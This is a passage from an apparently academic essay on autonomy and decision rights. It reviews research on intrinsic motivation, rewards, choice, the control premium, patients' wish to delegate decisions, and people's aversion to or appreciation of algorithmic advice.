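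Deci and Ryan's view of autonomy is close to philosophical accounts in which a motive is a person's own if she endorses it. In Enoch's terms, they are writing about non-alienation much more than sovereignty.

### From pressure to endorsement

Hardly anyone enjoys everything they have to do, so if people were autonomous only when enjoying themselves, they wouldn't be autonomous very often. Deci and Ryan answer that people can internalize what others demand of them, and distinguish four kinds of motivation by how fully people have internalized the demand. Suppose Ana is at medical school because her parents insisted, and a friend asks why she is spending Sunday learning the bones of the hand.

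1. External regulation: her parents will stop paying her rent if she fails.
2. Introjection: nobody is threatening her, but she would be ashamed of herself if she failed. She has taken in her parents' demand without agreeing with it, and now enforces it herself.
3. Identification: she thinks that doctors who know their anatomy make fewer mistakes, and she cares about that. She still finds the bones dull.
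4. Integration: she has also worked out how being a doctor fits with the other things she cares about, including the music she gave up.

On a bad Sunday, Ana might sit in front of the book with no motivation at all because she sees no hope of passing. On a very good one, she might find the anatomy of the hand so interesting that she keeps reading after she has learned what she needs. Deci and Ryan call that intrinsic motivation. They don't expect internalization to end in it, so Ana could fully endorse learning anatomy without ever enjoying it.

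Parents might not notice whether a child studies out of shame or conviction, because either could keep her at her desk. When Richard Ryan and James Connell asked schoolchildren in 1989 why they did their work, children who gave either kind of reason tended to try hard. But those who worked to avoid shame or guilt also tended to be anxious and to cope badly with failure, while those who thought the work mattered tended to enjoy school and cope well. These are correlations, and anxious children may be quicker to feel guilty.

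Deci and Ryan think that affection and a sense of competence can be enough for someone to adopt a rule, as children adopt the values of parents they love. But to make the rule fully her own, she must also be free to examine it and change it if necessary. This closely resembles the argument that people need to understand and revise their aims.

Experiments on forceful messages can't separate a wish for reasons from a wish for freedom, but an experiment that Deci and three colleagues published in 1994 comes closer. They gave people a boring task and varied whether the experimenter explained why it was worth doing, whether the experimenter acknowledged that it was boring, and whether the instructions stressed choice or control. Afterwards, people could carry on with the task or do something else. Explaining the task, acknowledging the boredom and stressing choice each led people to do more of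 the task in this free period and to value it more. Among people who had received at least two of these kinds of support, those who did more also tended to say they felt free and enjoyed it. Among the rest, those who did more felt less free and enjoyed it less, so the researchers concluded that they were acting on introjected pressure, which people have absorbed from others without accepting it as their own.

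An explanation therefore seems to help on its own, at least with a short, dull task, as we would expect from the argument's third step.

Later research mostly points the same way. In 2017 Steingut, Patall and Trimble pooled about two dozen experiments on giving people a reason for a task, and found that it generally led them to value the task more. Ntoumanis and colleagues (2021) pooled 73 experimental studies of health programmes based on the theory. The programmes had small to medium effects on behaviour, which persisted at follow-up. Behaviour improved more when people gained more reasons of their own for it, but feeling less pressured was not linked to greater improvement. This fits the view that people want more than to be left alone, though these programmes usually combine several kinds of support, so their effects can't be attributed to explanations alone.

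There is far more correlational evidence. Slemp, Ryan and colleagues (2024) combined hundreds of samples and linked support from parents, teachers and managers to motivation and well-being. *We know this much is (meta-analytically) true* (Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues, 2022) reviews the many earlier meta-analyses. In these studies, happy people may be more likely to describe their managers as supportive.

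### Paying people to do puzzles

The theory began with an unexpected result about money, from three experiments that Deci published in 1971 and that *Beyond Reinforcement* describes (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019). Deci suspected that a reward could leave people less interested in an activity once it stopped than they had been before. Most psychologists in 1970 expected a reward to make people do more of something while it lasted, and expected them to return to roughly where they started once it stopped.

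In the first experiment, 24 people came to the laboratory on three separate days to solve puzzles by assembling blocks into shapes. In the middle of each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, saying they could do more puzzles, read magazines or do whatever they liked, and someone secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. On the second day, half of them earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. On the third day, the experimenter told this group that the money had run out. During that day's break, they spent much less time on the puzzles than on the first day. Puzzle time didn't fall as much among those who had never been offered money.

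In the second experiment, two teams of four wrote headlines at a college newspaper. Deci paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks. The unpaid team kept getting faster, but the paid team improved little once the money stopped. In the third experiment, he went back to the puzzles and used praise instead of money, telling people, for example, that many others had failed to finish. Their interest held up, while interest declined among people who heard no praise.

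Deci explained this by distinguishing two effects of a reward. It can make people feel they are acting for the reward, which weakens their sense of acting from their own interest. It can also tell them that they are good at something, which strengthens their interest. Cash for each puzzle mostly has the first effect, and praise mostly has the second. In 1972 he found that paying people just for turning up did not reduce their interest, which fits the idea that payment does harm when people feel it controls what they do.

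These were weak experiments. The first result was only marginally significant, and Ryan and colleagues, who defend the theory, admit that a journal would very likely reject the paper today. But others found the same pattern. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) promised some schoolchildren an award for drawing, and days later those children drew less in their free time than children who had received no award. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) studied toddlers of about 20 months, who readily picked up things an adult had dropped. Toddlers who got a toy for helping later helped less than those the adult had thanked or ignored.

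Everyone in these experiments kept all their options. Likewise, if the adviser paid Ana for each hour she spent reading about medicine, she could still read about music. But if Deci is right, a new interest in medicine might not last after the payments stopped.

### The argument over rewards

In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled about 100 studies and concluded that teachers had no reason to avoid rewards. They found only slight harm, and only when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task. After critics attacked the analysis, Cameron and Pierce replied in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996) that the circumstances in which rewards do harm are easy to avoid.

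Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan published their own meta-analysis of 128 experiments in 1999. Of these, 101 measured what people did when left alone and 84 measured how interested they said they were. The table below shows the results for behaviour. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores are spread. The last column compares random pairs, as in the table on forceful messages.

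| Reward | Effect on later behaviour | In 100 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| For working on the task | -0.40 | The unrewarded person does more in 61 |
| For finishing it | -0.36 | The unrewarded person does more in 60 |
| For doing it well | -0.28 | The unrewarded person does more in 58 |
| Praise | +0.33 | The praised person does more in 59 |

In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) criticise Cameron and Pierce for mixing boring tasks with interesting ones, counting some behaviour while people were still earning the reward, and sometimes comparing rewarded people with the wrong control group. Cameron and Pierce also discarded about 20% of the results as outliers, while Deci and colleagues discarded about 4%.

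Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) held to their position in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, which they subtitled "The myth continues". Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, replied to another of Cameron's papers, saying that it had exposed no problem in their analysis and that her newest paper seemed to repeat the old errors. *The effect of choice and reward on motivation and performance*, a recent eye-tracking study, still describes the effect of rewards for good performance as a long-standing controversy.

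The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that promising people something just for doing an interesting task can reduce their interest later. Deci and colleagues were right to leave out boring tasks, because people have no interest in them for a reward to reduce. But a teacher deciding whether to give gold stars for spelling needs to know about boring tasks, and Cameron and Pierce's advice may be good for those. Neither side can say much about careers. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that virtually all the experiments used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing.

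The results also fit explanations that don't involve a need for autonomy. People might conclude from the payment that puzzles must be work, or resent losing money they had come to expect. Deci's account has the advantage of explaining why praise and unexpected gifts don't reduce interest, but the time students spend on a puzzle is too little evidence to establish a universal human need.

### Giving people a choice

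If people need autonomy, they should be more motivated to do a task when they have some choice in it. In an experiment by Miron Zuckerman and colleagues (1978), some participants chose three of six puzzles to work on, while the experimenter assigned three to the others. Those who chose spent longer on puzzles afterwards, when they were free to stop.

Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008), in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, pooled 41 studies. On average, having a choice raised people's interest in a task by 0.30 or 0.36 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method. Correcting for weak results that may have gone unpublished lowered the estimate to between 0.21 and 0.24. At that size, a person with a choice would be more interested than a person without one in about 56 or 57 of 100 random pairs. People with a choice also tried slightly harder and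 performed slightly better. The effects on learning were mostly positive but ranged from about −0.5 to +0.5 standard deviations.

The effect also depended on the kind of choice, in a way that doesn't fit the four-step argument well. Choices unrelated to the task's content, such as which icon to use in a mathematics game, raised interest more than choices between activities or between ways of learning. If people valued choice because it let them act on their own reasons, an important choice should have done more for them than a trivial one. Patall and colleagues suggest that trivial choices may work better because they take less effort. Picking an icon teaches a person little about her values, but she may also respond to being asked at all, which would fit Scanlon's point that being allowed to choose can mark a person as competent.

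Some choices did not help. In experiments by Terri Flowerday and colleagues, students who could choose their own pace spent less time studying and did worse on tests, and students without a choice wrote better essays. Deci and Ryan, working with Arlen Moller, offered a partial answer to such results in 2006. They argued that researchers sometimes tell people they have a choice while subtly pressing them towards one option, and they found that people persisted longer after a free choice than after a pressured one. Ana's choice would be pressured if the adviser told her to choose whatever she liked and then sighed whenever she mentioned the conservatory.

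### When mothers choose

Most of this research took place in North America. *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (Iyengar and Lepper, 1999) reports two studies with children there that tested whether choosing for oneself matters equally to everyone.

The New York Times Book Review's *Indecision-Making* (2010) describes an experiment in San Francisco's Japantown. About half the children were Anglo American, and the other half were children of Japanese or Chinese immigrants and spoke their parents' language at home. An experimenter called Ms. Smith showed each child six piles of anagrams, on subjects such as animals and food, and six coloured pens. Some children chose a pile and a pen. Ms. Smith appeared to choose for others, and she told the rest that their mothers had chosen. In fact, these last two groups got whatever the last child with a free choice had picked, so all three groups worked on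 the same material.

The effect sizes below come from Patall and colleagues. A plus sign means that children did better when they chose for themselves.

| Child's own choice compared with | Measure | Anglo American children | Asian American children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Smith's | Performance on the anagrams | +2.30 | +0.91 |
| Ms. Smith's | Free time spent on them | +2.58 | +1.15 |
| The mother's | Performance on the anagrams | +2.39 | -1.15 |
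| The mother's | Free time spent on them | +2.74 | -1.06 |

Anglo American children did much better when they chose for themselves than when someone else chose, and it made little difference whether that person was their mother or a stranger. Asian American children also did better when they chose than when a stranger did, but they did best of all when they thought their mothers had chosen. If we averaged the results for mothers and strangers, we would wrongly conclude that choice made no difference to Asian American children.

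In the second study, ten- and eleven-year-olds played a mathematics game in which either they or others chose trivial details such as their icon. Hernandez and Iyengar (2001) report in *What Drives Whom?* that Asian American children learned most when their classmates had chosen, less when they chose for themselves, and least when younger children at a rival school had chosen. European American children again did best when they chose for themselves.

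These effects are suspiciously large, so their direction is more believable than their size. A gap of 2.5 standard deviations is larger than the average difference in height between men and women, and each group in the anagram study had only about 18 children. Patall and colleagues treated several of the overall results from the two studies as outliers and reduced them before averaging.

This is not simply a difference between East and West. *Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) compares middle-class Indians with North Americans to see whether people everywhere treat choices as expressions of their preferences. It also cites evidence that working-class European Americans, unlike the middle-class students psychologists usually study, didn't particularly prefer a pen they had chosen themselves.

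### Did the children make their mothers' choices their own?

Hernandez and Iyengar conclude that psychologists have mistaken a Western ideal for human nature. In their view, people from cultures that stress independence want to be the source of their own actions, while people from cultures that stress belonging are often more motivated when the group is the source. On this account, a child who does what her mother wants is acting as part of a family, and it would be a mistake to explain her motivation in terms of a separate self.

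Defenders of self-determination theory reply that the results fit the theory. Autonomy in their sense requires a child to endorse what she is doing, and she can endorse a choice made by someone she trusts. Iyengar herself comes close to this view in a line quoted in the review, where she says the children's preferences and their mothers' wishes "were practically one and the same". The Asian American children's poor performance when Ms. Smith chose also supports the reply, because it shows that they still cared who decided and didn't regard a stranger's choice as their own.

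This reply could explain any result. Children who do well when someone else chooses can be said to have endorsed the choice, and those who do badly can be said to have felt controlled. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers have to find out whether people endorse what they are doing without inferring it from how well they do.

Valery Chirkov, Ryan and two colleagues (2003) tested this with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They asked about cultural practices, some of which stressed the individual and others the group, and about why people would follow them. The reasons ranged from outside pressure to full agreement. People in different countries had internalized different practices, but in all four countries, those who followed their practices more willingly tended to report greater well-being. If willingness had made no difference in South Korea, that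 would have counted against the theory.

The study is limited because people reported both their own willingness and their own well-being, and cheerful people may agree more readily with whatever their culture expects. It also can't show what happens to a child when her mother chooses for her.

Bao and Lam (2008) came closer to testing that, in four studies with Chinese children. When children felt close to the adult who chose for them, they were about as motivated as when they chose for themselves. When they didn't feel close, they were more motivated by their own choices. But feeling autonomous in Deci and Ryan's sense went with higher motivation either way. This is good evidence that making a choice differs from endorsing it, and that endorsing it may matter in more relationships.

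A sharper test would use children who love their mothers but think their mothers have chosen badly for them. Hernandez and Iyengar's account suggests that such a child might work hard anyway, because the choice came from the family. Deci and Ryan should predict that she would lose interest, or keep going only out of guilt.

The broader claim that everyone needs autonomy is harder to test. Deci and Ryan say that no one develops healthily without it, so a single clear exception would refute them. But they also say that people can adapt to being controlled and claim to value a life that is harming them, which makes it tempting to explain away apparent exceptions. Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) describe autonomy as a way of functioning that shows in physiology and behaviour as well as in what people report. Such evidence would help test the claim if researchers said in advance which signs of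 harm they expected, and accepted the result when a contented, obedient person showed none.

Even if the theory survives such tests, it gives Ana only a limited case against the adviser. Suppose the adviser enrols her in medicine without asking, and she trusts the adviser so much that she embraces the decision, as the children embraced their mothers' decisions. Her need for autonomy, as Deci and Ryan define it, could be fully satisfied. If she still has a complaint, it is Feinberg's, that the decision was hers to make, and we can't determine whether he is right by measuring her motivation or well-being.

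## What people will pay to decide for themselves, and when they would rather not

In most experiments on choice and motivation, choosing costs people nothing, so the results don't show how much they want to choose. Economists have tried to measure this by making people pay for the choice. They call the entitlement to make a particular choice a decision right. The control premium is the expected value, or average payoff, that a person gives up to keep a decision right.

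The premium people will pay to decide for themselves is hard to measure because choosing usually has practical benefits too. If Ana won't let the adviser pick her savings account, she may distrust the adviser or think she will find a better account herself. An experimenter has to remove every such reason and see whether she would still pay to choose.

### The delegation game

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) reports a two-part experiment. In the first part, a "principal" starts with the decision right and can pass it to an "agent". Whoever holds it then picks one of two projects and sets an effort level, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Effort costs points, but only for the person who decides. Usually the principal earns more from one project and the agent from the other, but both would rather the project succeed than fail.

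Each round runs as follows.

1. The agent privately states the project and effort he would choose if he got the decision.
2. Without seeing his answer, the principal sets a minimum effort. If the agent's effort reaches it, he gets the decision. Otherwise she keeps it.
3. The principal states the project and effort she would choose if she kept the decision.
4. She sees what she would face if she kept it, next to the worst she could face if she handed it over, and can change her answers.

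Her best minimum is the effort at which she would be equally happy keeping the decision or handing it over. If she sets it lower, she may hand over a decision she would rather keep, and if she sets it higher, she may keep one she would rather hand over. This is true whatever she expects the agent to do, so her opinion of him doesn't affect the measurement.

Suppose Ana is the principal in one of these games. Her favourite project pays her 220 points if it succeeds, the agent's favourite pays her 190, and either pays her 100 if it fails. If she keeps the decision, she would set her effort at 60, which costs her 36 points and gives her a 60% chance of success. That means a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, an average of 136. If she cared only about average points, she should hand over the decision to any agent who offers an effort of at least 40, because an effort of 40 gives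 her a 40% chance of 190 and a 60% chance of 100, which also averages 136.

But Ana demands an effort of 60. An agent who just met that demand would give her a gamble worth 154 on average. She treats this as no better than keeping the decision, so the decision right must be worth 18 points to her:

value of the control lottery + intrinsic value of the decision right = value of the delegation lottery

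136 + 18 = 154

She can lose points this way. If the agent had offered an effort of 50, handing over the decision would have earned her 145 points on average, but she would have kept it and earned 9 fewer.

Averages are misleading if Ana dislikes risk, so the experiment has a second part. Each principal later saw 20 lotteries in random order, two from each of the ten games she had played. The instructions didn't mention agents or decisions, and nobody told her that her own choices had produced the lotteries. For each one, she named the smallest sure payment she would take instead. The computer then drew a payment at random. She received it if it was at least as high as the one she had named, and otherwise she played the lottery, so her best strategy was to answer honestly. If deciding had no value in itself, she should have named the same payment for both lotteries from a game, because she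 had treated them as equally good when she played it.

The 69 principals, mostly students in Zurich, valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more on average. Of the principals, 83% put a positive value on deciding and 16% a negative one. The average value was positive in all ten games. When the experimenters doubled all the payoffs, the premium roughly doubled too, so people weren't just paying a small fixed fee to feel in charge.

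The 16.7% comes from the 2013 working paper, whose final version appeared in *Econometrica* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014). In a later paper about teams, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) report the same figure for the published version. They also repeated the experiment with 60 principals in Cologne and got 17.0%. Measured in average points rather than the prices people named, however, the Zurich delegation lotteries were worth only 7.1% more than the control lotteries.

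### Other explanations for the premium

The same person prices both lotteries, so her attitude to risk affects both prices and can't by itself create a gap between them. The lotteries also include the other player's payoffs, which accounts for generosity or spite.

Bartling and colleagues tested several other explanations. People who were more averse to losses in a separate task didn't have higher premiums, which counts against the idea that they hated losing something they already held. 91% of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their own payoffs, which suggests that most didn't think they were luckier when they acted for themselves. A principal might also want to punish a lazy agent. She keeps the decision only if his effort falls short of her minimum, and she could then set a low effort herself to hurt him, which would make her control lottery worse. But the gap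 was larger when principals had set higher minimums, whereas punishment should matter most when an agent fails to meet a very low one.

Confusion is harder to rule out because the game is complicated. The principals had to pass a test on the rules, and their minimums rose and fell with the payoffs roughly as they should have, so they were probably not answering at random. A few may still have misjudged the point at which they were indifferent.

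Discussion may reduce the premium. Buffat and colleagues had 30 pairs of people play as joint principals, who could chat online and had to agree on every answer. The pairs' average premium was 17.6%, about the same as for individuals. But it was only 8.6% in the 21 pairs where both members were content with how they had made decisions, and 38.7% in the other nine, where at least one person had felt excluded or had given up. If talking to a sensible partner halves the premium, part of it may be a mistake that people would correct on reflection. However, the researchers didn't control which pairs got on. Conflict may have made people cling to the decision, or people who cling to decisions may be harder to work with.

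### Is it just overconfidence?

Most people who insist on deciding for themselves probably think they are good at it, and some of them are wrong. In ordinary life, this belief is an obvious alternative to the explanation that people value deciding for its own sake. It can't explain the Zurich result, because dice determined whether a project succeeded and everyone knew the odds.

To separate the two, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, had people at the University of Delaware look briefly at 20 logic questions, ten that they would answer later and ten that a partner would answer. For each question, they estimated the chance that the person assigned to it would get it right. They then made ten choices between two bets. One bet paid $20 if they answered one of their own questions correctly, and the other paid them $20 if their partner answered one of the partner's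 questions correctly. The screen reminded them of their estimates but didn't show the questions again.

People with accurate beliefs who wanted only money would have bet on themselves half the time. These people's actual beliefs justified doing so 56.3% of the time, but they did it 59.9% of the time. Overconfidence accounts for about two thirds of the excess and the control premium for about a third. The premium mattered most when people gave up little expected money by betting on themselves. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, people bet on themselves in 65.8% of choices, though their estimates justified only 53.8%.

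The published version makes the premium look more important. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports that people bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, when their beliefs justified doing so 56.4% of the time. On these figures, overconfidence explains only about 43% of the excess. The working paper also gives 64.9%, but for a separate group who saw the questions while choosing and never estimated their chances. People may bet on themselves more often without their own estimates in front of them.

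Both versions put the average premium at 8% to 15% of what people could expect to earn from the bets, but many people paid nothing. In the working paper, 69 people chose as if they had a consistent price for control. On a cautious reading, that price was zero for 45 of them, while 18 would pay to depend on themselves and six to depend on their partner.

It is also debatable whether this experiment is about decision rights, because the partner never made choices for anyone. People chose between the bets themselves, and they gave up money so that their payoff would depend on their own performance. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* proposes that a preference for authorship, meaning a desire for the outcome to be partly one's own doing, could explain both this result and the Zurich one. Choosing would then be just one way to satisfy that preference.

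### What people are paying for

If the premium is real and overconfidence doesn't explain all of it, people could still be paying for very different things. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) distinguishes independence (not having another person's decision affect you), power (deciding for someone else or affecting what they get), and self-reliance (carrying out your own decision).

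Researchers repeated the Zurich experiment in France and Japan with different kinds of agent. Some principals again played against a person. Others played against a computer program that set its effort at random. With no other person involved, only a wish to rely on themselves could make them keep the decision. For a third group, the same program decided on behalf of a person who shared in the payoffs but had no say, so these principals could have power over that person without being affected by anyone else's decisions.

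Subtracting one group's premium from another's gives the value of each motive. The table shows it in points.

| Motive | How they calculated it | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Human agent minus program deciding for a person | -1.1 | -12.1 |
| Power | Program deciding for a person minus program alone | +5.9 | -9.5 |
| Self-reliance | Program alone | +36.5 | +40.9 |

In both countries, self-reliance was the only one of the three motives that was clearly different from zero. The researchers had expected all three to matter.

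The four-step argument predicts self-reliance rather than independence. Ana objects to someone else deciding for her, but her complaint in the third step is that she wouldn't grasp the reasons, and she would grasp them no better if a coin had decided. A wish to act on one's own understanding should persist even when no other person is involved. Ferreira and colleagues did find self-reliance.

They did not find, however, that self-reliance comes from a wish to understand. They measured it as whatever remained when nobody else was in the game, which could equally be pride or habit. The principals understood the game just as well whoever decided. They also got no results until the end of the session, so they couldn't learn from choosing or revise anything as a result. The experiment is good evidence for the argument's first step, that people care how choices come about, but it hardly bears on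 the rest.

Independence may still matter. Each group in each country had only 41 to 58 principals, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Neri and Rommeswinkel used a different design and found that independence mattered but power didn't.

A larger and simpler experiment also points towards independence. In *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026), 1,422 people recruited online first made ten choices between two lotteries. A computer adjusted one lottery after each choice until it found a pair that the person liked equally. People then said whether they would pay various prices to choose between those two themselves or would rather leave the choice to a stranger. Since they liked both lotteries equally, they had nothing to gain by choosing. Those who kept the choice did split almost evenly between the two lotteries, 49.3% to 50.7%.

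On average, people paid 5% of the lottery's value to make this pointless choice. When a coin toss replaced the stranger, the average payment fell by half but stayed above zero. So about half of this premium seems to arise because another person would otherwise decide. Across the two studies, part of the premium has nothing to do with other people, part may come from a dislike of interference, and there is little evidence that people pay out of a love of power.

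The average payment was less than seven pence, and the median was under 1% of the lottery's value. People who paid more didn't score higher on standard questionnaires about how autonomous people feel, including one that draws on Deci and Ryan's work. They may therefore have been paying for something other than the autonomy that Deci and Ryan say people need to thrive.

### People who pay not to choose

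The average also combines people with opposite preferences. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, 53.8% of people paid to choose, giving up 14% of the lottery's value on average. Another 27.1% paid to have the stranger choose, giving up 9% on average, even though the decision was very easy. The remaining 19.1% wouldn't pay either way.

Some of them may have liked leaving the matter to chance, since a stranger's choice is rather like a coin toss. The experiment doesn't separate this from a dislike of choosing. Even so, more than a quarter of people declined something they are assumed to want in the four-step argument, and plenty of evidence from outside the laboratory shows that they are not unusual.

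### Patients who want the doctor to decide

The best-known example comes from medicine. Wendy Levinson and colleagues (2005), in *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making*, analysed a survey of 2,765 American adults. They found that 96% wanted their doctor to offer them choices and ask for their opinion, but 52% wanted to leave the final decision to the doctor, so at least 48% wanted both.

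This combination is less odd than it sounds, because someone who hears the options can object to an unacceptable one and can see what she is handing over. Scanlon's patient with the two antibiotics is in the same position. The combination also fits the argument's exception for decisions a person has authorised. But 44% of the same sample preferred to rely on their doctor for medical knowledge rather than look for it themselves, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that people want to decide based on their own understanding.

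Later surveys disagree about how common this is. Betty Chewning and colleagues (2012) reviewed 115 studies of patients' preferences. In half of the studies from before 2000 and 71% of the later ones, most patients wanted to share in decisions. Hyo Jung Tak and colleagues (2013) found that among more than 21,000 people admitted to a Chicago hospital, 96% wanted information about their illness and treatment, but 71% preferred to leave the decisions to their doctor.

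Being ill may change how much control people want. Lesley Degner and Jeffrey Sloan (1992) asked members of the public to imagine having cancer, and 64% thought they would want to select their own treatment. Among people newly diagnosed with cancer, 59% wanted the doctor to decide. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as age. Still, healthy people's opinions are evidently not a very good guide to how much control patients want.

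The question may also combine two different tasks. Raisa Deber and colleagues (1996) surveyed patients in Toronto who were having an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels. The researchers separated problem solving, such as working out what is wrong and what each treatment would probably do, from decision making, such as judging whether a longer life is worth a risky operation. Patients largely wanted the doctor to solve the problem but wanted a part in the decision. Someone who says in a survey that the doctor should decide may be thinking mainly of problem solving.

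### Too many jams

People may also avoid a choice because it has too many options. In *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a California supermarket with either 24 or 6 kinds of jam. The larger display drew 60% of the shoppers who passed it, and the smaller one drew 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

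This became one of the most famous results in psychology, but other researchers have had trouble repeating it. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found that the average effect of having more options was almost exactly zero. The effect varied a great deal, and in some experiments more options clearly helped. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) tried to explain this variation and concluded that large assortments cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult (because time is short, for example), when people don't know what they like, and when they intend to choose rather than just browse.

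People therefore do not generally suffer from too much choice, but the conditions under which they do are fairly common in important decisions. Pension funds, for example, are hard to compare, and few people have a favourite. Iyengar, Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang (2004) studied the pension plans of nearly 800,000 American employees and found that for every ten additional funds a plan offered, the share of employees who joined it was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. The companies that offered more funds may also have differed in other ways.

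None of these studies shows that people want someone else to decide. A shopper who walks away from 24 jams might be happiest choosing from a shorter list herself.

### Not wanting to be the one who chose

Some people hand over a decision because they don't want to be responsible for it. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) tested this with groups of four. One player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to himself and a partner and 1 each to the other two. He could also delegate the choice to the partner, who would gain as much as he would from the unfair split. When the partner chose the unfair split, the two players left with 1 point mostly punished the partner and largely spared the player who had delegated. Bartling and colleagues add that some players delegated even when nobody could punish them, perhaps to avoid thinking of themselves as unfair.

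This may explain an odd finding from the Zurich experiment. Once the experimenters had allowed for how useful deciding was, the premium people put on it was lowest in the games with the sharpest conflict of interest. One would expect people to cling to a decision most in those games, because deciding is most useful when the other person wants something different. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people enjoy a decision less when it comes at someone else's expense.

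*Passing the Buck* (Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham, 2016) found that people were more likely to delegate choices that affected others than choices that affected only themselves, especially when all the options were bad. They preferred to delegate to someone who was in a position to take the blame, even if that person knew no more than they did. Avoiding blame is a different motive from that of the patients, who relied on a doctor's knowledge.

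Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed French and American parents whose newborns had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had made the decision themselves, while in France the doctors usually had, unless the parents objected. The American parents tended to feel worse afterwards. The two countries differ in many other ways, but people who imagined such decisions in experiments also felt worse when they had to choose. They disliked both making the choice and giving it up.

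### What people keep and what they hand over

The Zurich premium grew with the stakes, but that can't be true everywhere, because some of the decisions people most want to hand over are matters of life and death. Whether people want to decide for themselves seems to depend less on what they stand to gain or lose than on whether they could forgive themselves for getting it wrong.

Suppose Ana's adviser offers to take over several of her decisions. She is going abroad and needs malaria tablets. The right choice depends almost entirely on facts she doesn't have, so she will probably be glad to let the adviser pick, as long as the adviser first asks about her allergies. She also has to choose among 40 health insurance plans. She has preferences here, such as how large a bill she could stand, but comparing the plans would take days. She may want the adviser to cut the list to three and leave the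 rest to her.

Then her grandfather falls into a coma, and the family asks her whether the hospital should keep him alive. Nobody knows better than Ana what he would have wanted. By the standard Deber's patients applied, she should keep this decision for herself, because it depends on values rather than medical facts. But whatever she says, her answer may trouble her for years. She might reasonably want the doctors to make a recommendation that she can agree to, so that she has a say without feeling that she alone ended his life.

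Ana's choice between medicine and music doesn't closely resemble any of these cases. It depends on what she cares about, has only two options, and would harm no one either way, and people usually want to make choices like that themselves. But she doesn't fully know what she likes, which is one of the conditions that make choosing a burden, and she could easily regret either career. She might ask the adviser to decide just so that she won't be to blame if she is miserable at forty.

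If she does ask, she has authorised the decision, and neither Feinberg nor Darwall could say that the adviser had taken anything from her. Mill would still think she was making a mistake, because she would be giving up one of her few chances to find out what she wants in order to protect herself from regret. At forty she would probably blame herself for having asked.

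## How people respond when machines decide or advise

Ana may care whether her adviser is a person or a computer program, though the discussion so far applies to both. She could trust a program less because it has never had a career, or more because it gains nothing from her decision. Psychologists have studied reactions like these for more than a decade. In early experiments they mostly found people refusing a machine's help when they should have accepted it, but in many recent ones they have found people relying on machines when they shouldn't.

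### Aversion and appreciation

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) let people bet on either a human's forecasts or an algorithm's in tasks such as predicting how well students would do at business school. The algorithm's forecasts were better, but people who had seen it perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, a term that now covers any preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's when the algorithm does better.

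"Overcoming Algorithm Aversion" (2018) reported that many more people chose to use an algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered, so people seemed to want some control without being particular about how much.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) gave people identical advice on questions such as how much a man in a photograph weighed, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it more weight. The researchers called this preference algorithm appreciation. It was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professional forecasters, who were less accurate as a result.

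*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) points out that the two findings come from different conditions, since Dietvorst's participants had just seen the algorithm fail and Logg's hadn't.

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) ran nine studies and found that people didn't want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, even when the decision turned out well, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. But *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI above humans at upholding moral rules that somebody else had already set, because they assumed AI had no ulterior motives. A clothing company, for example, might use AI to check that its suppliers obey a ban on forced labour.

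*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines hundreds of these results, from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each task on how capable people would think AI was at it and how much it called for personal treatment. When AI seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50. If one person judging the AI were randomly paired with one judging a human, the person judging the AI would be more favourable in about 58 of 100 pairs in the first case and about 36 in the second. Career advice presumably belongs with the second, since Ana would want advice suited to her in particular.

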